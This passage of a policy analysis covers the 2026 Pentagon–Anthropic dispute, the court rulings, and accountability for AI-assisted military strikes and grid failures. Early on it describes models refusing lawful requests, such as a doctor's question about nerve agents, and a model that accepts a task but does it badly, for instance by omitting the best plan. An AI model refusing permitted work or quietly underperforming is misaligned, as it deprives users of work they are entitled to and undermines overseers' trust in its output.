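The duty to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy also covers subcontracts. An agency can terminate for convenience and normally pays for work already done. It can instead terminate for default, which means it treats the contractor as having failed and may charge it for a replacement. The memorandum does not specify how many incidents make up a "pattern of conduct", so a vendor cannot tell when it is close to losing its contracts.

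### Behaviour that training leaves in the model

Neither rule does much to address trained behaviour. An army doctor planning treatment might ask a model how a nerve agent affects the lungs. The request is lawful and the contract permits it, but the model may refuse because the question resembles a request for help with chemical weapons. This can happen even though the vendor has not disabled or modified anything since delivery.

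Something similar happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where staff used the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude. The model refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to correct this, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Nothing in the court record suggested that the CDC thought the model's limits were malicious.

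A buyer can reduce a model's refusals of lawful requests before accepting it. Testers could collect such requests from real work and count the refusals, and the contract could set a maximum rate. The department could also order a specially trained version or adapt an open model itself. NSPM-11 requires systems to be steerable, which gives agencies a basis for asking vendors for these terms.

These measures have limits. A count of refusals would miss a model that accepts a task but does it badly, for instance by leaving the best option out of a list of plans. Developers also train models to have broad tendencies, which are hard to remove one at a time. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas writes that Anthropic trains Claude on "high-level principles and values" and also disables specific tasks. Retraining a model to accept more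 military requests might also make it more willing to follow an attacker's hidden instructions.

The government may be unable to force a company to do this retraining. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) argues that Anthropic would have had to create new models to satisfy the Pentagon, and that compelling it to do so would violate its freedom of speech. The argument relies on *303 Creative LLC v. Elenis*, in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not compel a designer to create wedding websites with messages she rejected. The comparison may not fit, because the limits in dispute were contractual and the public record does not show whether the military version of Claude would have refused the disputed tasks. The government can also buy from someone else.

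### How the dispute with Anthropic developed

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Department of Defense began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while those limits were in force.

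In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the department asked Anthropic to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also said AI made things possible in surveillance that "existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

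Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, later testified that Anthropic had offered exceptions if officials called the company for authorisation in real time. If so, the department had a concrete reason to worry, since a commander under attack cannot wait for a company's approval. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military decisions beyond its usage limits.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without its limits on use. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had already offered several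 times to help the department move to another vendor.

On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Department of Defense six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even unrelated business. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this wider ban. Michael completed a four-page justification on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

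### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth used two laws that let the department exclude risky suppliers, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The laws are worded differently.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest description of the act | To "subvert" a system | To "manipulate" a system |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
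| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by 2 to 1 |
| Finding on free speech | The government punished public criticism | The government responded to the refusal of a contract term |

Lin concluded that section 3252 concerns covert acts, and that openly insisting on a contract term is not one. The evidence on technical access also favoured Anthropic. Once Claude is on a national security system, the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see what users ask it. To change the model, Anthropic must train a replacement, which cloud providers and the department test before use. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but the government later relied on the risk of a sabotaged update. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

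The D.C. Circuit majority emphasised trained behaviour and uncertainty. Katsas wrote that restrictions in Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Michael's evidence for that dispute was that an Anthropic executive had raised questions about the use with another contractor. Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to the use.

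The majority also interpreted the statute broadly. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the judges used ordinary dictionary meanings, under which "deny" can mean declining to allow something, so the risk depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress was concerned with deliberate subversion through deception, and objected that a contractor could now become a risk by enforcing its own contract. Her objection is serious, although CCIA represents technology companies and supported Anthropic in court.

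The two interpretations of the statutes can both be valid because the laws differ. The findings on free speech conflict more directly. Lin relied on the timing and the documents. The department had accepted the limits for two years, and Michael complained in his memorandum of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". This is substantial evidence that publicity affected the decision. The majority's explanation, that the department simply would not accept the contract, accounts better for a decision to stop buying Claude than for a ban on contractors' unrelated business.

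The government's better argument concerns the behaviour a developer trains into a model before delivery, but that argument applies to every vendor. Before ruling, the court asked whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling Claude "a fundamental black box", which is equally true of the models that replaced it.

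Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the litigation, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, finds support for Anthropic in the law's legislative history. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected on 20 November that the court would agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The designation under section 4713 stands until the full court acts.

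### The move to other vendors

Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90 percent of the AI work on classified systems had moved from Anthropic's models to others (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven had switched months earlier. The department had ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September. It was now nine days past that deadline and had spent more than six months replacing one supplier.

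Michael also said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both, but he gave no test results. He called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whoever made it, because any vendor can fall behind. This is a good argument for NSPM-11's policy of buying from several vendors, which also weakens any one company's bargaining position. However, different models can share the same errors, and the policy does not remove behaviour trained into a model. It also gives testers more models to check for such behaviour.

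The department had told Anthropic that it had to accept all lawful uses to join GenAI.mil, so OpenAI, Google and xAI have presumably agreed to some version of that condition. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

OpenAI has been the most specific in public about its terms. It announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI said the contract allowed all lawful purposes but excluded mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, with reference to existing law and policy. It also said it would keep control of its safety software. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, told his staff that this was "safety theater".

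Much depends on the contract's exact words. A ban on surveillance adds almost nothing if it merely repeats the law, but it could still protect people after the law changes if it holds the department to the rules in force on the day of signing. If OpenAI can use its safety software to block requests from a fielded system, it may have the kind of power that NSPM-11 later prohibited.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has disclaimed any say over particular operations. Beadon, Moody and colleagues, on the technology blog Techdirt, quote a transcript in which Altman mentions the strikes on Iran and tells employees, "You don't get to weigh in on that." Anthropic took almost the same position on individual operations, but it disagreed with the department over two categories of use, set in advance.

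Google and xAI have published less about their terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether either negotiated similar exclusions.

### Whether the no-disable rule could slow a safety fix

Suppose a vendor discovers that its newest model misreads a common type of map reference once in every 200 requests. Military staff make 2,000 such requests a day, so they receive about ten wrong locations a day. On a commercial service, the vendor could go back to the previous model within an hour. If it has to wait five days for the government to approve the change, staff will receive about 50 wrong locations in the meantime.

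Letting the vendor act alone would also be dangerous. A planning team might lose the model during an evacuation, or a hurried correction might introduce a worse fault. The rule matters most for services that run in a vendor's cloud. It makes little difference on a closed network, because the vendor cannot reach the model and the department has to install any replacement.

NSPM-11 restricts companies and adversaries, not the department's own officials, who can still switch a system off immediately. The department could therefore avoid most of the delay by preparing for it:

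- The contract requires the vendor to report a dangerous fault within hours.
- An official with authority to suspend the model is on call at all times.
- The last approved version stays installed, so staff can return to it without waiting for new tests.

With these arrangements, staff might receive one wrong location instead of 50. If the older version has the same fault, the official could block map requests and keep the model running for everything else. The government could also approve certain emergency changes in advance, which would arguably satisfy the requirement for "knowledge and approval". But NSPM-11 does not name anyone to give urgent approvals, and an agency that hasn't chosen someone before the first emergency will lose time.

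### When the government interrupts the supply

Masnick reports in Techdirt that on 12 June 2026, a week after Trump signed NSPM-11, Anthropic shut down access to two advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the administration had placed export controls on them. The administration was responding to a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, which Amazon had reported to the government. Access returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare.

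The models were only about a week old, so few organisations can have depended on them. A 19-day interruption would be much more serious for a utility that had used a model for a year to plan repairs after storms. NSPM-11 offers no protection against such an interruption because it does not cover private utilities. Even for military systems, it restricts companies and adversaries but not the Commerce Department.

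A second vendor would have been adequate protection in June, but would help less if officials restricted a whole class of models because they shared a dangerous ability. An organisation that needs continuous service could keep an older model on its own computers, so that it would not immediately lose the model if the vendor withdrew access or was ordered to stop selling it.

### Who should set the limits

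The argument for government control starts with democratic accountability. Voters can remove a President and Congress can withhold money, but neither can dismiss a company's chief executive. Soldiers also need to know before a mission what their equipment will do. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses, even if it does not intend sabotage. Katsas expresses a similar fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

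This argument is strongest when the law is clear and someone independent can enforce it, and weaker when the executive branch writes the rules that limit its own actions. For example, the Secretary of Defense can revise Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, and a contract that permits any lawful use will then permit whatever the revision allows. Surveillance law also has gaps. Government agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine such records into detailed accounts of millions of people's lives.

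A developer's first argument for keeping some control is that it knows the product. An aircraft manufacturer sets a maximum load because it knows when the wings may fail, and buyers don't usually call this a veto over their operations. Anthropic could make the same argument for limiting the use of its model in autonomous weapons. But a limit based on reliability should be open to testing, and should end if the model passes. The company's objection to mass surveillance is mostly moral, since a more accurate model would make it more effective.

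A company may also refuse business on moral grounds, as Lin's ruling accepts, and the department may then choose another supplier. This leaves both sides free to choose but gives the public little protection. If one vendor refuses to support mass surveillance, the surveillance can still go ahead if another agrees. Terms of use also depend on trust, because the developer cannot see how a classified unit uses its model.

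Congress could set limits that apply to every vendor and every administration, so that no company would lose contracts by insisting on them. A statute could specify which kinds of bulk analysis of Americans' data need a warrant and what evidence of reliability an autonomous weapon must have. Passing a statute would probably take longer than negotiating a contract, and a badly drafted limit might outlast the technology it was written for. Congress could start with a smaller change, specifying whether the government can treat an American company as a supply-chain risk for openly refusing a contract term.

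## Who answers when an integrated system causes harm

When AI contributes to a mistaken strike or a power failure, only people and organisations can answer for it, because software cannot stand trial or pay damages. After a strike, the main routes to accountability are military discipline and criminal law, and victims' families can almost never sue. After a blackout in the United States, regulators can fine the utility and customers can sue, but contracts and old liability rules largely determine who pays.

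### A strike on a wrongly nominated target

Suppose targeting software nominates a building as a missile store. The building became a clinic two years ago, but the database still lists it as military. An analyst confirms the label using the same database, a military lawyer finds the attack lawful on those facts, and a commander approves the strike, which kills thirty patients and staff.

The law of war requires attackers to take feasible precautions, which include verifying that a target is military. "Feasible" means practical in the circumstances, and investigators judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. A commander could hardly justify not checking a recent photograph of a building if nobody was firing from it and the check would have taken two minutes. A commander whose troops were under rocket fire from the same street would have a better defence.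 AI can make the duty more demanding, because once software can compare every target with last week's images in seconds, lack of time is a poor excuse for skipping the comparison.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility in international criminal law, commanders are guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. Software is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime, so this doctrine does not make the commander guilty of the false nomination. The commander answers for approving the strike. Knowingly attacking a clinic is a war crime, but attacking one because of an honest and reasonable mistake is not. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, which means being aware of a serious risk and ignoring it, is enough for a war crime. US military law also punishes dereliction of duty, for which negligence can be enough.

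Other people had duties too, and an investigator would have different questions for each of them.

| Who | Duty | Question for the investigator |
|---|---|---|
| The database's owner | Keep entries current | Had anyone reported that the building had changed use? |
| The analyst | Verify the nomination | Did the analyst look at anything besides the database? |
| The lawyer | Advise on whether the attack is lawful | Did the lawyer know how old the information was? |
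| The commander | Take feasible precautions | Which checks did the commander skip, and why? |
| The office that bought the software | Test it and explain its limits | Did users know that it does not look for outdated entries? |
| The vendor | Meet the contract and disclose known faults | Had the same fault appeared elsewhere? |

The Department of Defense also requires its lawyers to review new weapons before it acquires them. The review would probably not have saved the clinic, because the lawyers assess whether troops could ever use the weapon lawfully, not whether a particular target is correct. The department also might not classify software that only nominates targets as a weapon.

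After a suspected mistake, a commander usually appoints an officer to interview those involved and recommend action, then decides which findings to accept. Criminal charges are rare. After a US aircraft killed 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted nobody, because investigators concluded that the errors were unintentional. The department disciplined no one after a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

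### Why families can rarely sue

Under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the federal government without its consent. Congress consented to many negligence claims in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, but it excluded claims over combatant activities in wartime and claims that arise in a foreign country. Either exclusion would defeat a claim over the clinic.

Suing the vendor is not much easier. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of passengers on the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down sued both the government and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis system. A federal appeals court rejected both claims because of the combatant-activities exception. The United States paid the families $61.8 million in 1996, in a settlement with Iran. The Supreme Court has since taken up *Hencely v. Fluor*, which concerns how far this protection covers contractors who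 break military instructions.

A vendor can also use the government contractor defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). The vendor must show that the government approved reasonably precise specifications, that the product met them, and that the vendor warned the government of any dangers that only the vendor knew about. The defence suits a custom-built missile part better than a commercial language model, because nobody can precisely specify everything the model will output.

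The state secrets privilege is another barrier because it lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security, and a judge may dismiss a case that cannot proceed without that evidence. The families would need the logs showing why the software nominated the clinic, and those logs are almost certainly classified. The department can choose to make condolence payments, but families have no right to them.

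### What investigators have found about Minab

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 closely resembles the clinic example. The research group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Iranian state media have given higher totals. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so what outsiders know of its findings comes from anonymous officials.

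Those officials seem to have changed their view of AI's role. In March they told The New York Times (2026) that investigators had considered whether AI was to blame, but that human error was more likely. In September people involved in the review described three failures to Bloomberg: bad intelligence, outdated satellite images and too much reliance on the Maven Smart System. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises their account. Maven received the site labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility, along with other candidate targets, and recommended it for the first day of the war. Some users expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions, though it is unclear why.

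Both accounts can be true. People left the wrong label in the database, and trust in Maven may then have removed a chance to notice it. Neither account shows that Maven mistook a school for a base, or that a team without Maven would have caught the error from the same records. No one has reported that the software ordered the attack. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision, but he was giving an opinion, not describing the investigation.

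The US military already had information that could have saved the school. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database (The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report). The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

The most serious allegation is that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about badly outdated intelligence for "expediency", according to sources cited in Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. If this is true, those commanders could not claim that they had no warning. But the allegation is hard to reconcile with the account of users who were waiting for Maven to warn them. The databases may have held warnings that never reached the users' screens, or different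 people may have seen different things. An investigator would need the system's logs to find out.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The addition suggests that an automatic check was technically possible, which is relevant to which precautions were feasible, though it does not prove that the earlier version was defective.

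In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and that the United States had acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian site. Human Rights Watch's *Middle East conflict attacks on civilians and harms to children must end* (2026) had already called on the United States to investigate the strike as a war crime. The UN findings are not legally binding, and the mission could not compel American officers to testify. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

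### A power failure

Suppose a utility lets an AI controller shift electricity between high-voltage lines. In a heatwave hotter than any in its training data, the controller overestimates how much current one line can carry. The line heats up, sags into a tree and shuts down. Neighbouring lines overload, and 200,000 customers lose power for eight hours.

Regulators would start with the utility, because the grid's reliability standards bind the companies that run the grid, not their software suppliers. Those companies must keep lines within safe limits whatever tools they use. In 2003, an alarm-software failure at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, helped a local fault grow into a blackout that affected about 50 million people. The standards were voluntary then, so regulators could not fine the company for breaking them. Congress made them enforceable in 2005, and after a 2008 blackout, Florida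 Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million.

The contract determines how the utility and its vendor share the loss. Suppose the blackout costs customers $20 million and the utility $3 million. The utility pays the vendor $500,000 a year, and the contract, like many others, caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees.

| Who | Loss before any claim | Loss after the utility claims under the contract |
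|---|---|---|
| Customers | $20 million | $20 million |
| Utility | $3 million | $2.5 million |
| Vendor | None | $0.5 million |

The vendor knows the model best but bears about 2 percent of the loss. Customers bear 87 percent unless they can win in court.

Winning a negligence case would be difficult. In many states, customers must prove gross negligence, because the utility's approved terms of service protect it from claims of ordinary negligence. After New York City's 1977 blackout, a grocery chain won because a jury found Consolidated Edison grossly negligent. But the state's highest court rejected a claim by a tenant who fell on unlit stairs, because the landlord bought the electricity for that part of the building. A factory that lost production but suffered no physical damage would usually fail too, since negligence law seldom covers purely financial losses.

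To decide whether the utility was careless, a court might use a test that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if its cost is less than the expected loss it would prevent:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the reduction in the chance of an accident and *L* is the loss. Suppose an independent device that stops the controller from overloading a line costs $50,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of this blackout from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. It prevents an expected loss of 0.008 × $23 million, or $184,000 a year, so a utility without one looks careless. The customers' lawyer could also cite the joint federal guidance on AI in operational technology, which recommends safeguards of this kind. Though the guidance is voluntary, after an accident it can be used as evidence of what a careful operator would have done.

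People who have no contract with the vendor would mainly have to sue it under product liability law. They would have to show that the product was defective, for example because a safer design was practical or because the vendor failed to warn that the model's training data included no such heat. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product-liability claim go ahead against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's death. A controller built into grid equipment should be easier to classify as a product than a model that a utility uses through the cloud.

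### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the difficulty would remain even without the legal obstacles. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. Neither the maker nor the user of a learning machine can fully predict or control it, because its behaviour depends on what it has learned. Matthias concluded that these machines do some harm for which it would be unfair to blame anyone.

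In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to an autonomous weapon that kills soldiers trying to surrender. He argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned buyers that the weapon would sometimes choose badly, or to blame the commander who launched it but could not control its choices. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a war can be just only if someone can answer for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

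The usual reply is that people can be responsible for a risk without being able to predict each accident. An army that buys shells knowing that 2 percent will fall short can't predict which ones, but it is still responsible if it fires them over a village. Officials can likewise assign duties before anyone uses an AI system. The developer has to disclose known faults, the buyer has to test the system, and the commander has to keep it away from tasks for which its error rate is too high. If someone neglects one of these duties and people die, that person is responsible, as with any other negligence.

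The reply works well when someone has neglected a duty. But people may also die when everyone has done their job, because no system is perfect. The law can compensate victims without blaming anyone, but the barriers to civil suits rule this out for most victims of a strike. Another danger is that the last person to act will be blamed, even if that person had seconds to decide and little information. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone".

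Minab does not fit the philosophers' examples well because, as far as anyone has reported, Maven did not learn unforeseeable behaviour. An analyst's note never reached the right database, officials left an old label in place for years, and commanders were in a hurry. It is not hard to find people who had duties, but no one outside the Pentagon has the power to make them explain themselves.

### Accountability through the chain of command

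NSPM-11 makes commanders, directors and agency heads "responsible and accountable" for the use of AI. This is reasonable because they have the authority to stop using a bad system.

However, the wording is narrower than it appears. In the text the White House published, these officials must ensure that "these obligations" are met, and the obligations in that paragraph concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. That paragraph does not mention mistaken strikes, for which commanders answer under older military law. The memorandum also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. Some of the people involved, such as the vendor's engineers and the staff of another agency who maintain the target database, are outside the commander's chain of command.

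To prevent errors, a commander needs to know how often the system is wrong about this kind of target in current conditions. In an Air Force Times article on Ukrainian drones, one interviewee says that automatic targeting finds less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. The commander also needs to know how old the underlying evidence is, whether any database carries a warning, and which checks the software does not perform. Before Minab, some of Maven's users apparently did not know which checks it left out. If the office that fielded the system never told them, it bears much of the responsibility.

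### The records an investigator would need

After the strike on the clinic, an investigator would need at least four records.

| Record | Why it matters | What it might show about the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Model and software version | An update may have changed the system since the strike | The same fault is still in use at other headquarters |
| Inputs and their dates | They help separate bad data from a bad model | The "missile store" label was several years old |
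| Recommendation, exactly as displayed | A language model may give a different answer if someone asks again | The building ranked third, with no warning on the screen |
| Approval | It identifies who decided, when, and what they had opened | The commander took 40 seconds and opened no photograph |

The system has to save these records at the time. If staff correct the database the next morning, an investigator who checks it a week later will see a clinic and may wonder how anyone could have made the mistake. Storage is not a serious obstacle. At 50 megabytes per target, the records for 1,000 targets would take up 50 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick.

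Logs can show that a photograph was on the screen but not that anyone looked at it properly, so investigators still need interviews. They also need the records kept where the command under investigation cannot restrict access to them. CNN's sources said Central Command had "locked down" the Minab interviews so that only a handful of officers could read them, even though other commanders might have used them to avoid further mistakes.

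### Oversight in practice

The department has cut the staff whose job was to prevent such strikes. According to Bloomberg's sources, its civilian-harm teams have shrunk by about 90 percent in recent years, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site before the attack. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that Hegseth's cuts there had stopped its work on updating no-strike lists, which record schools, hospitals and other protected places. Congress had ordered the department to create that centre in 2022. It is unknown whether a full team would have caught the error, but part of its job was to check whether a target was a school. The department's test office also lost staff, so fewer people now examine the software or its consequences.

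The Minab investigation has been slow to produce a public answer. An officer from outside Central Command submitted findings in April, and Central Command was still reviewing them in the summer. By early July nobody had ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts study all the available images and intelligence. An official told CNN that the investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that the delay reflected failures going back years. Even if that is true, the command that carried out the strike still decides when the public gets an answer. After the Kabul strike in 2021, the department accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

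Members of Congress have used most of the means they have for getting an answer:

- In March more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what part Maven had played.
- In June senators tried to withhold his travel money until he handed over the report, according to Associated Press' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026).
- In July lawmakers again demanded the findings, as Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, also said that Congress had not received enough information.
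- In October Representative Jason Crow asked for a release date by the 26th.

Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) covered reports in mid-October that officials planned to withhold the document until after the midterm elections. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

Congress also requires a yearly report on civilian casualties from US operations. The statute does not require the report to identify strikes in which software nominated the target. Adding this information would take little effort and would let lawmakers compare strikes with and without AI.

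Auditors have mostly examined how the Defense Department manages AI rather than what happens when the AI fails. In 2023 GAO found that the department had no department-wide guidance on buying AI and had not defined its AI workforce. The Pentagon inspector general's 2022 evaluation of Project Maven covered contract management, not the accuracy of targets. The inspector general is better placed than GAO to investigate a particular strike, because the office is inside the department and does not need a field commander's permission. But the Secretary can block an inquiry into sensitive operations if Congress is notified, and the President can dismiss the inspector general, as Trump did in January 2025.

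Outsiders also cannot easily find out who runs Maven. Since its redesign in November 2026, the Super Intelligence Office's website has named only Cameron Stanley and his principal deputy, Andy Mapes. Colonel Molly Solsbury became Maven's program director in the summer but has reportedly left, and spokespeople would not tell Vincent who holds the post now. "Who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail," said Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official. A unit that finds a dangerous fault in Maven, or a researcher who wants to report an outdated target, can no longer look up the person responsible for fixing it. Congress can still ask for the name, and the redesign does not change anyone's legal duties.
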